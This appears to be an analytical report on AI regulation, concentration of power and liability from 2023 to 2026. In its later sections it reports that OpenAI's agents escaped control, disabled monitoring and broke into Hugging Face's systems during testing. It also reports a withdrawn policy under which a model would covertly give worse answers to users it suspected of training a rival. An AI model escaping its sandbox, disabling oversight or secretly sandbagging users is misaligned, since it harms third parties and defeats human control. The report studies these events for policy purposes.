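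Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* compares a single project with several on racing, concentration of power and security. It concludes that it is very unclear which would be better, but tentatively judges that centralising is probably worse because it concentrates power. *All Watched Over* (2026), by an AI safety researcher, argues more firmly that no company, government or AI system should have a monopoly on intelligence. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest a less drastic option, a cautious public project that competes with private companies without the government taking them over. In their model, this project makes private developers more careful too.

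### The case for openness

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, computer scientist Andy Konwinski argues for wider access to advanced AI. He accepts that it could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but he objects to a few companies deciding who may do research at the frontier and which questions they may study. He cites an Anthropic policy that could have made a model give worse answers, without notice, to users who appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic withdrew the policy after criticism. Konwinski thought the main problem was that the company believed the decision was its to make.

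On safety, Konwinski argues that medicine and aviation improved because many people could find mistakes and challenge accepted ideas. He proposes a research commons, in which universities, companies and public bodies would share frontier-scale computing power, access to the best models and skilled staff. Governments and philanthropists would help pay for it. He admits the commons couldn't match the largest companies' budgets, but thinks scarcity might lead its researchers to methods the companies had overlooked.

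Gan's model gives some unexpected support to openness. If every developer published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the common speed limit. But real companies publish late and keep some work secret, and foreign rivals can use whatever they publish. The model covers catastrophic failures and loss of control, but not criminals who misuse published methods. Konwinski wants the frontier to keep advancing, so he might not welcome such a large slowdown.

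People can learn from a plane crash how to prevent the next one, but a catastrophe caused by AI may leave no chance to do so. The commons would therefore be most useful if its researchers could examine a company's new models before release. They might find dangers that the company had missed or concealed, though they still couldn't delay the release.

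## AI rules and the charge that they favour large companies, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new federal agency. It would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of any company that broke its safety standards. Altman said he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects. In July, researchers, many of them with ties to OpenAI or Google, published the white paper "Frontier AI Regulation". It proposed safety standards for the most capable models, a duty to register and report them, and possibly licences for developing or releasing them.

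OpenAI had the best model at the time, so critics suspected that it wanted the government to keep competitors out. The main American and European laws passed since then do not require a licence, but critics have raised the same suspicion about most proposals to regulate frontier AI.

### Licences and the imbalance of power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, answered the white paper within days in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that because AI models are general-purpose tools, nobody can guarantee that one is harmless, just as nobody can build a computer that can't be used to write blackmail letters. A regulator who insists on safety can therefore approve only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT, while the company's own staff keep the full model. The staff can retrain it, study its inner workings and use it to build the next one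 faster. As AI becomes more powerful, their advantage grows over everyone else, including the officials who are supposed to supervise them.

Howard expected people denied access to steal models or spend the roughly $100 million he thought it cost to train one, so that access would go to the rich and the unscrupulous. He also thought that a licensing board with the final say over who may build such a technology could become the most powerful group in the world. He preferred to regulate how people use AI, for example with safety checks before anyone connects it to a chemical laboratory or other sensitive equipment.

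Later events have weakened some of Howard's argument. He thought limits on computing power would fail because volunteers could train models together on their gaming computers, but the models near the frontier have come from companies with large stocks of specialised chips. He also argued that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But in 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems during internal training and tests. Even if a test counts as a kind of use, rules for hospitals and laboratories would not have covered it.

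His point about unequal access is harder to answer. A licence to build a powerful model does not by itself limit what the company may do with the unrestricted version. A licensing law would need separate rules for internal use. Without them, it could make the public safer from criminals but more dependent on the licence holders.

Howard also thought that data, chips and AI-assisted research were already concentrating the industry. Others in the 2023 debate argued that AI centralises power by default, because rich organisations can train larger models and because the owner of an AI system can control it far more completely than an employer can control staff. A developer can try thousands of instructions on copies of a model, retrain it if it does not follow them, and restore the original if the retraining goes wrong. Regulation can reduce or increase this centralisation, depending on whom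 it restrains.

Pauses are the clearest example. Suppose the leading laboratories are four months ahead of everyone else. If a government stops all of them for four months while the followers carry on, the lead could disappear. In practice the followers would probably gain somewhat less than four months, because they learn partly from the leaders' published models. If the government stops only half of the leaders, the other half gain four months on their closest rivals and may end up alone at the frontier. Slower progress in chips might also reduce centralisation, since large organisations gain most from having more chips, though this is closer to a guess.

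Badly aimed rules could also harm safety. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* makes this case through very short stories. In one, a researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities, but her manager makes her work instead on its trouble recognising people with facial tattoos, because an outdated rule requires it. In another, officials approve huge training runs at established AI companies and defence contractors but refuse a small group's harmless experiment. The large companies know the officials and how to fill in the forms. Fiction can't show how often such things would happen, but a size exemption would not prevent either of them.

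### California and New York

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the first American bill with strict duties for frontier developers. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and at least $100 million to train, and some versions adapted by other developers at a cost of $10 million or more. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, said these thresholds would exempt most smaller start-ups, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). Developers would have had to take precautions against catastrophic harm, report incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down completely. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were.

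The shutdown rule caused some of the strongest opposition, because an open-weight developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers. Legislators eventually limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. Without that change, the rule could have stopped even a rich company from publishing a large model's weights, so a threshold based on size would not have protected open release.

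Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main objection, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which is almost the reverse of the charge that regulation protects large companies. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the public could get a false sense of security. He also objected to applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it for something risky.

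Lawmakers cannot easily satisfy both complaints. Exempting small developers protects competition but does not cover a small developer with a dangerous model, and by 2026 models several months behind the frontier could build working attacks on web browsers. Applying the law to everyone would cover that developer but also burden thousands of harmless ones.

California chose the exemption in SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law has the same computing threshold as SB 1047 but much lighter duties. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, records the legislature's wish to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Every developer above the threshold must publish some basic facts about a new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Only developers with annual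 revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The revenue of parent and sister companies counts, so a large technology company can't avoid these extra duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

Very few companies meet both conditions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that only three models had public estimates of training computation above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number is probably higher, because developers often keep this figure secret.

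Reliable figures for the cost of compliance are scarce. Suppose that a covered company spends $5 million a year on it, enough to pay for a fair number of lawyers and testers. That is 1 per cent of revenue for a company just over the $500 million line. For Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*), it would be less than 0.01 per cent. So larger companies still have a fixed-cost advantage over smaller ones that the law covers. But a developer that can afford a training run of this size has much bigger expenses than compliance.

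New York's RAISE Act started out stricter than California's SB 53 and moved towards it. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026. The amendment replaced a computing-based definition of large developers with SB 53's revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The new maximum for a first violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The act takes effect in January 2027.

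*Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* (Andrews) attributes the changes partly to technology industry pressure. The industry obtained lighter duties for its largest members, whereas Stigler expected companies to ask for barriers against newcomers. California and New York also considered compulsory outside evaluations but dropped them amid industry opposition. Illinois kept them in a 2026 law that will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors.

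### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers developers of much smaller models. It imposes basic duties, including technical documentation and a copyright policy, for general-purpose models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. At 10²⁵ operations, it presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The EU's AI Office can add smaller models to this group, which partly addresses Newsom's objection.

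These thresholds are easier to compare as dollar costs. If a modern AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it needs about 69,000 hours to perform 10²³, which costs about $140,000 at $2 an hour. The figures below use the same assumptions and cover one successful training run, excluding the cost of staff, data and failed experiments.

| Rule | Training computation | Rough computing cost | Further condition |
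|---|---|---|---|
| EU, basic duties | 10²³ operations | $140,000 | None |
| EU, systemic-risk duties | 10²⁵ operations | $14 million | AI Office can add smaller models |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ operations | $140 million | Training cost of at least $100 million |
| SB 53, basic duties | 10²⁶ operations | $140 million | None |
| SB 53, main duties | 10²⁶ operations | $140 million | Revenue above $500 million |

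A start-up with one wealthy backer can cross the EU's lower threshold, and a well-funded one can cross the higher threshold without any revenue. CSIS's count implies that about eighteen models were above the higher threshold in May 2026, compared with three above California's. The EU AI Act exempts open-source developers from some basic paperwork, but not from the duties for systemic risk.

A code of practice explains how to comply with the EU AI Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and France's Mistral among those that signed it, while Meta refused. Mistral is far smaller than the others, so its signature suggests that a challenger can accept the code, though it had already raised a lot of money. The code normally requires an outside evaluation, but a developer can skip it if it can't find a suitable evaluator or if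 the model is similar to one already considered safe enough.

The duties applied from August 2025, but for a year the AI Office could not punish anyone for breaking them. It relied on technical discussions with developers, which the European Commission still calls its first tool of choice. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that on 2 August 2026 the Office gained the power to demand information, examine models, order changes, restrict access to the market and impose fines. This gives it some real control, although developers still don't need its approval before they release a model.

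The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, while one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15 per cent of its turnover. The Act requires fines to be proportionate, so a small company has reason to expect less than the maximum. But investors deciding whether to back it may still consider that its maximum fine is five times as large a share of turnover.

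Enforcement so far has consisted mainly of questions to companies. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the recent failures at AI laboratories as the first test of the new powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business news service Yicai).

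The EU has also postponed the rules that would affect the largest number of small companies, which cover "high-risk" uses of AI such as software that helps to choose job applicants. Many of the businesses that make such products will never train a frontier model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside products that already have safety rules, so any effect on these businesses is mostly still to come.

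The American and European laws can't easily explain the small number of frontier developers. Inflection and Adept dropped out before any of these duties applied, and Meta and Amazon released strong models afterwards. But Meta and Amazon are very large companies, and a count of developers leaves out the start-ups that founders decided not to create. The laws are also too new and too lightly enforced to show what strict regulation would do.

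### China's prior review

China has regulated chatbots heavily since August 2023. Before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, a company must register the service and pass a security assessment. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, supervises the process. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies are to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers are acceptable.

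China requires prior approval for AI services and still has several competing developers, which is strong evidence against the view that licensing inevitably creates a cartel. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services, 238 of them in that year. The list greatly overstates the number of developers, because many of the services run on another company's model. But DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu, the maker of GLM, all compete with models of their own, and several have published the weights of models that come close to the frontier.

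These companies' success doesn't show that approval helped them compete, because other factors could explain it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so Chinese developers have a large home market without their strongest foreign rivals. National and local governments also support them with money and computing power. American export controls gave them a reason to get more out of fewer chips. There is no similar country without a review to compare with China, so nobody can say whether China would have had more or fewer developers without one.

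The Chinese review also differs from the licensing that worried Howard. Officials look mainly for forbidden political content, discrimination and violations of privacy. A company can prepare for such a test in months, while an American drug company may need years of clinical trials before it can sell a new drug. Preparing a few thousand questions also costs little compared with training a leading model.

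This makes China an awkward example for supporters of regulation too. A chatbot can pass a test of political content and still help someone attack a computer network. The rules also concern services for the Chinese public, so they leave considerable room for internal research and for publishing weights that people abroad can download. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose offensive cyber abilities impressed British government testers. Many developers have survived prior approval in China, but that does not show they could survive a demanding test for catastrophic risk.

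### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

By 2026 some of the companies wanted more than disclosure. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory testing of the most powerful models in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, based on the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft. He wanted qualified outsiders to test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed, he proposed.

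Amodei had earlier supported only transparency laws, because he thought nobody yet knew which tests would matter. He had learned from Anthropic's own voluntary rules that a fixed list of requirements can go wrong. He wrote that requirements that turn out to matter very little may take up 95 per cent of the work, while the list misses some of the biggest risks. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how good AI had become at finding weaknesses in software. A law passed now could still have the same defect and would be harder to correct than a company's policy.

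Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework at the same time. It would apply only to developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test closes a gap in SB 53, whose main duties do not apply to a developer that has raised billions from investors but has no sales. Covered developers would have to hire an independent evaluator, who could read their unredacted risk reports and publish any disagreements.

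The framework is more cautious than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airliner can't carry passengers until the government has certified it, whereas Anthropic offers legislators several ways to "block or deter" a dangerous model. Under the mildest, an agency could act only on a short list of violations, such as an inadequate evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk, and would have to sue the company for a remedy. For imminent dangers, Anthropic suggests temporary orders or fast-tracked lawsuits. This approach protects companies from arbitrary officials, but the agency might only learn of a problem after the release, which would be too late for an open-weight model.

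In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that the leaders of the largest laboratories were coming to agree on regulation. It said that their companies already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complicated certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder. Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, argued in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that only rich companies could afford independent testing and that a ten-person start-up could never keep up with the paperwork. He compared Anthropic to a drug company that designs an approval process so expensive that no generic competitor can enter the market.

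Miller does not mention the thresholds. A ten-person start-up would have to earn $500 million from AI or spend $1 billion on research before the framework applied to it. His argument is a valid objection to compulsory testing for everyone, which Anthropic did not propose.

Three other points support the charge of capture more strongly. Anthropic's framework would let the agency review the thresholds every year and might eventually replace them with capability tests, so an exemption that protects small companies today could shrink. Customers may also prefer a model that has passed an official test, even when the law doesn't require it, much as websites favoured Google after the GDPR. An open-weight developer large enough to be covered would face a harder decision before release than a closed one, because nobody can recall published weights.

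Amodei denied that he wanted to ban open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he asked for narrower measures, including tighter controls on chips for authoritarian governments and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. There may be good security reasons for both. But distillation is one of the main ways trailing companies can catch up cheaply, and restricting it would protect Anthropic's lead more directly than safety testing would.

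OpenAI's proposal from the same month described the pre-emption of state laws in much more detail than the thresholds, the measurements or the organisations that would do the assessing, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup* (2026). A law that settled pre-emption first could cancel existing duties before their replacement was ready. Anthropic would allow pre-emption only if Congress passed rules at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal, and only for the functions those rules covered.

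### Baker, Sacks and Amodei in August

The dispute became public in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker appeared on the *All-In* podcast. Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense".

Baker thought governments had only two ways to handle a dangerous AI. They could judge it too dangerous to distribute and leave it to a few companies and politicians, or judge it too dangerous to concentrate and spread it as widely as possible. He preferred the second, because people with absolute power have rarely used it well, according to a summary by the Japanese site TechFeed. David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast and President Trump's former AI adviser, agreed with him. Sacks warned that a "DMV for AI", named after the offices where Americans queue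 for driving licences, would delay models pending approval and put the United States at a disadvantage to China.

Amodei called this a false choice in a post on X. He wrote that fair institutions can spread power, and compared them to courts, which may seem stuffy and elitist but protect weak people better than a mob does. He pointed out that the laws Anthropic had supported exempted smaller companies, and that the company wanted stricter tests for frontier models than for less advanced ones. He also thought open weights only shift power towards whoever owns the most chips.

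Amodei overstated one point when he wrote that SB 53 completely exempts companies below its revenue threshold. A developer with little revenue and a sufficiently large model still has to report incidents and publish basic information. These duties are light, so his general argument still holds.

Some arithmetic can test his claim that tougher tests for the leaders help challengers. Suppose a follower is 90 days behind, and the leaders must wait 30 days for a test that the follower doesn't need. The gap in release dates shrinks to 60 days. The delay would hurt the leaders because, according to the policy analyst Dean Ball (quoted in Willison, 2026), they earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. But if the follower needs the same test once it reaches the same level, the gap returns to 90 days. Amodei supports testing open-weight models when they get close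 to the frontier. That is sensible for safety, because a dangerous ability is just as dangerous when it arrives later, but it removes most of the advantage challengers would gain from the leaders' delay.

Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, answered Sacks by pointing out that San Francisco regulates restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000. This shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant costs far less than developing a frontier model. Airlines and drugs are closer comparisons, and heavy regulation did protect established companies in those industries. Kahn also noted that China's rules on labelling AI content are stricter than America's. Sacks could fairly reply that labelling rules aren't the safety tests he was worried about.

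Most existing laws fit neither of Baker's two options, which are to reserve AI for a few chosen companies or to distribute it widely. SB 53, for example, makes the largest developers disclose more and places few demands on everyone else. Wide distribution is also harder to achieve than Baker implied, because open weights have not changed who can afford the largest training runs.

But he had good reason to worry about politicians. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. Officials could evidently stop a release without a new law or the published standards and court review that Anthropic had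 asked for. Private negotiations are likely to favour companies with connections in Washington.

### Which rules keep small companies out

The duties in SB 53 and RAISE are unlikely to keep many companies out of the market. They require little beyond publication and reporting, and the more expensive duties apply only above a level of revenue that few challengers have reached. But they also do little to stop a dangerous release. The EU's basic duties reach much smaller developers, but mostly require documentation. Its systemic-risk duties are a bigger burden for a start-up, because they depend on computation alone, so a company may have to meet them before it has any customers.

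Requiring prior approval for every model would pose the greatest risk to competition of any design. The harm would depend on the length and cost of the test, as the difference between chatbot approval in China and drug approval in America suggests. Legislators could limit it by charging for tests in proportion to a developer's revenue, or by paying for them from a common fund. Anthropic suggests pooled funding mainly to keep evaluators independent of the companies they examine, but it could also spare small developers the full price of an evaluation. Strict deadlines for the agency would also help, since a start-up is more likely than a rich company to run out of money while waiting six months for a decision.

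A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would be better for safety than one based on revenue, because it would cover a small developer whose model could help someone make a biological weapon. Such a developer should face a barrier. The harder problem is measuring the danger cheaply enough that developers of harmless models can quickly show they don't need the full test.

Who writes the tests also matters. In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Altman and Elon Musk praised the idea, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and answers to a government agency. Without that supervision, the leading developers could write tests that suit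 their own models and make everyone else pass them.

Even a well-designed safety law would not remove the main causes of concentration, including start-ups' dependence on cloud companies that sell competing models. Ramzanali and Lenhart therefore want a new agency that would enforce competition rules alongside safety testing. This might help small developers more than another exemption from paperwork.

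## Courts, insurers and public opinion acting on AI companies

The frontier AI laws of California and New York mostly require large developers to publish information and report incidents. They don't settle who pays when a model hurts someone. According to the second part of the concentration claim, large developers will be held responsible anyway, by courts, insurers, customers and investors. By late 2026 the developers faced many lawsuits and had changed their conduct in a few ways, most clearly to protect children.

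### Deaths, chatbots and settlements

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intense conversations with invented characters on the chatbot service Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed their technology. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead, including claims that the app was a badly designed product. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

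In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This ban is the best example of changed conduct in the chatbot cases, because the company gave up part of its business. The lawsuits were not the only pressure on the company. By the time it announced the ban, federal regulators had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and California had passed a law on them. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and several others on undisclosed terms.

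OpenAI also acted quickly after its first major case. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him. OpenAI introduced parental controls about five weeks later. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had meanwhile spoken to Sam Altman about the case and felt "encouraged" by the company's response, according to Bloomberg News' *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Bonta had unusual influence at the time because he could have gone to court to block OpenAI's planned restructuring.

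The parental controls didn't stop the lawsuits. Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and Altman (giga.law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Cites 'Litany of Harms' Caused by ChatGPT*), and eight more states sued the company on 14 October 2026. The eight states have the same lawyers, and many of their claims resemble those Meta settled in August (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). In the same week, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Another family alleges that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter, who had epilepsy, to stop taking the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

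In most of these cases the person who died had been using the chatbot. A harder case is the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, where the victims had no connection with OpenAI. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow also disputes that the First Amendment protects the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Whether a developer can be liable to strangers matters beyond this case, because the victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon would mostly be strangers to the developer too.

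Copyright owners have had an easier time suing AI companies than parents who blame a chatbot for their teenager's death. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, for downloading roughly half a million books from pirate libraries. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files. Anthropic had a strong reason to settle, because American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully copies, even if the owner can't prove a loss. For half a million books, that could have reached $75 billion. But the judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, so Anthropic could carry on training. The parents can't claim comparable damages set by statute, and they have to prove that the chatbot caused the death.

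### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general California statutes, so he did not need an AI law to sue. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A section of the nineteenth-century Civil Code lets officials act against a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a whole community shares.

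Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived people by promising secure test environments and constant oversight while it was removing safeguards from experimental models and ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also claims that such testing endangers anyone whose computer is connected to the internet. OpenAI told his investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

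The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and remove the danger. It also wants the company to repay money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the violations, and it wants the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its operating company, to pay $2,500 each per violation. The total penalty depends almost entirely on what a judge counts as a violation. If the judge counted eighty losses of control, the penalty would be 80 × $2,500 × 2, or $400,000. If the judge counted every Californian who relied on a false promise, and there were a million, it could reach $5 billion. California has won large sums through similar counting. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of surgical mesh, after the trial judge counted individual brochures and other communications as violations.

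OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the suit appears to single out one company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, also quotes him as saying that since July OpenAI had, among other steps, published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The company had promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. The suit can't have caused changes that OpenAI began before Bonta filed it, but the prospect of a suit may have helped prompt them, because more than a dozen attorneys general had already asked the company to preserve its documents.

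A court order could matter more than the penalty. If a judge told OpenAI how to isolate its experiments and could punish it for disobeying, someone outside the company would have some control over its tests. The order would cover only OpenAI, however, and might come too late to affect the models now in development. California's public nuisance case against lead paint makers, for example, began in 2000 and wasn't settled until 2019, for $305 million. Courts elsewhere have been less willing to apply nuisance law so broadly. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against an opioid maker, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product.

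### Three kinds of liability

Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot built on another company's model, and the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose that injures a patient. Under negligence, the patient has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Under product liability, the patient has to show that a product was defective, which for a design defect often means proving that a safer design was feasible. Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, a company has to pay for the harm it causes however careful it was.

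| | Developer of the model | Business that deploys it | Maker of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Did it test, release and monitor the model with reasonable care? | Did it choose a suitable model and supervise it properly? | Was it reasonable to publish the weights, knowing that others could remove the safeguards? |
| Product liability | Fits an app for consumers better than an internal test, where nobody has sold anything | Applies more easily to a seller of software than to a hospital, which mainly provides a service | Doubtful if the model was free or someone else altered it |
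| Strict liability | Applies only if courts compare building frontier models to blasting | Unlikely for ordinary use | Applies only if courts treat publication itself as abnormally dangerous |

The law professor Ryan Calo doubts that American courts will impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Without strict liability, most plaintiffs would have to prove negligence or a defect. Negligence is hard to prove while there is no agreed standard of reasonable care. Anat Lior, another law professor, points out that courts can sometimes infer fault from what happened. For example, a jury doesn't need to understand a self-driving car's software to find fault if the car runs a red light.

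Lior thinks the frontier laboratories are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that companies which host or deploy a model may deserve a share. This partly supports the concentration claim. Responsibility is harder to divide when a model's weights are open, since a business may modify the free model, run it on a third company's computers and give it to a customer who misuses it. The developer may then be able to pay damages but be hard to blame, while the business that made the mistake has no money.

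Legislators can change who pays for harm without setting any safety standard. A European directive that applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 treats software as a product and makes it easier for injured people to prove a defect. It exempts free open-source software supplied outside a business, such as a model shared by a volunteer, but a company that builds that model into its own product would still be covered.

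### Weil, Ramakrishnan and the incentive not to look

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues for strict liability. He objects that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. If a driver hits someone, the court asks whether she was speeding or texting, not whether she needed such a large car or should have made the trip. Similarly, a developer that runs all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the standard safeguards were likely to fail. The court might never consider whether the developer should have released a poorly understood model at all.

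Suppose a developer has followed every accepted practice and expects to earn $3 billion from releasing a model, but the remaining risks have an expected cost to other people of $5 billion. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing and releases the model. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $2 billion, so it waits until it can make the model safer, as Weil would want.

The weakness of this argument is that some benefits also go to people who never pay the developer. If those people gained $4 billion in the same example, the release would be worth $2 billion to society, but strict liability would still stop it. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence partly because it takes better account of such benefits. Weil expects customers to cover the cost of liability through higher prices if AI is worth the risk. That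 works for benefits to customers, but a developer can't charge everyone who gains from a scientific discovery.

Ramakrishnan would also make negligence easier to prove. If a model does something that would be a crime or a serious wrong if a person did it, such as breaking into a company's servers, he would let the victim's case reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. He would also let people recover for some financial and emotional injuries that negligence law often excludes. These changes would bring his position closer to Weil's.

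His more worrying argument is that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. For example, a model might have a hidden flaw that has a 10 per cent chance of causing $1 billion in harm and would cost $50 million to fix. If the company never looks for the flaw, victims might have only a 10 per cent chance of proving negligence, so it expects to pay $10 million. If it finds the flaw and does nothing, an internal memo might raise that chance to 80 per cent and the expected payment to $80 million. A company that finds the flaw will therefore fix it, preventing $100 million in expected harm, but it would have been $40 million better off if it had never looked.

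Strict liability would remove this temptation, because the company would expect to pay the full $100 million whether or not it had looked. But victims would still have to trace the harm to the model, and a company's own research may let them do so. Ramakrishnan thinks no change to liability rules can fully solve the problem.

California's suit against OpenAI gives AI companies reasons both to withhold safety findings and to disclose them. Bonta cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise, so a company lawyer might reasonably conclude that the research should have stayed private. But Bonta is also suing over misleading promises, and he accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. A company that keeps quiet therefore also takes a legal risk, at least after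 an official starts asking questions. A duty to test and report would be more reliable because it would apply before anyone had been hurt, and Ramakrishnan concludes that such advance regulation is urgently needed.

### Harm that no company can pay for

Weil considers an accident that kills a million people. American agencies value preventing one death at around $13 million in their cost-benefit studies, which would put the harm at about $13 trillion. Funding rounds in early 2026 reportedly valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $380 billion. Valuations change quickly, but a company worth $1 trillion could pay less than 8 per cent of the harm, even if it sold everything for its full value.

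Suppose a precaution would cut the yearly chance of this accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. It would prevent $6.5 billion in expected harm a year but save the company's owners only $500 million, so they would have no financial reason to spend more than that on it. Shavell's problem of the firm with too few assets therefore applies even to the largest companies in the world.

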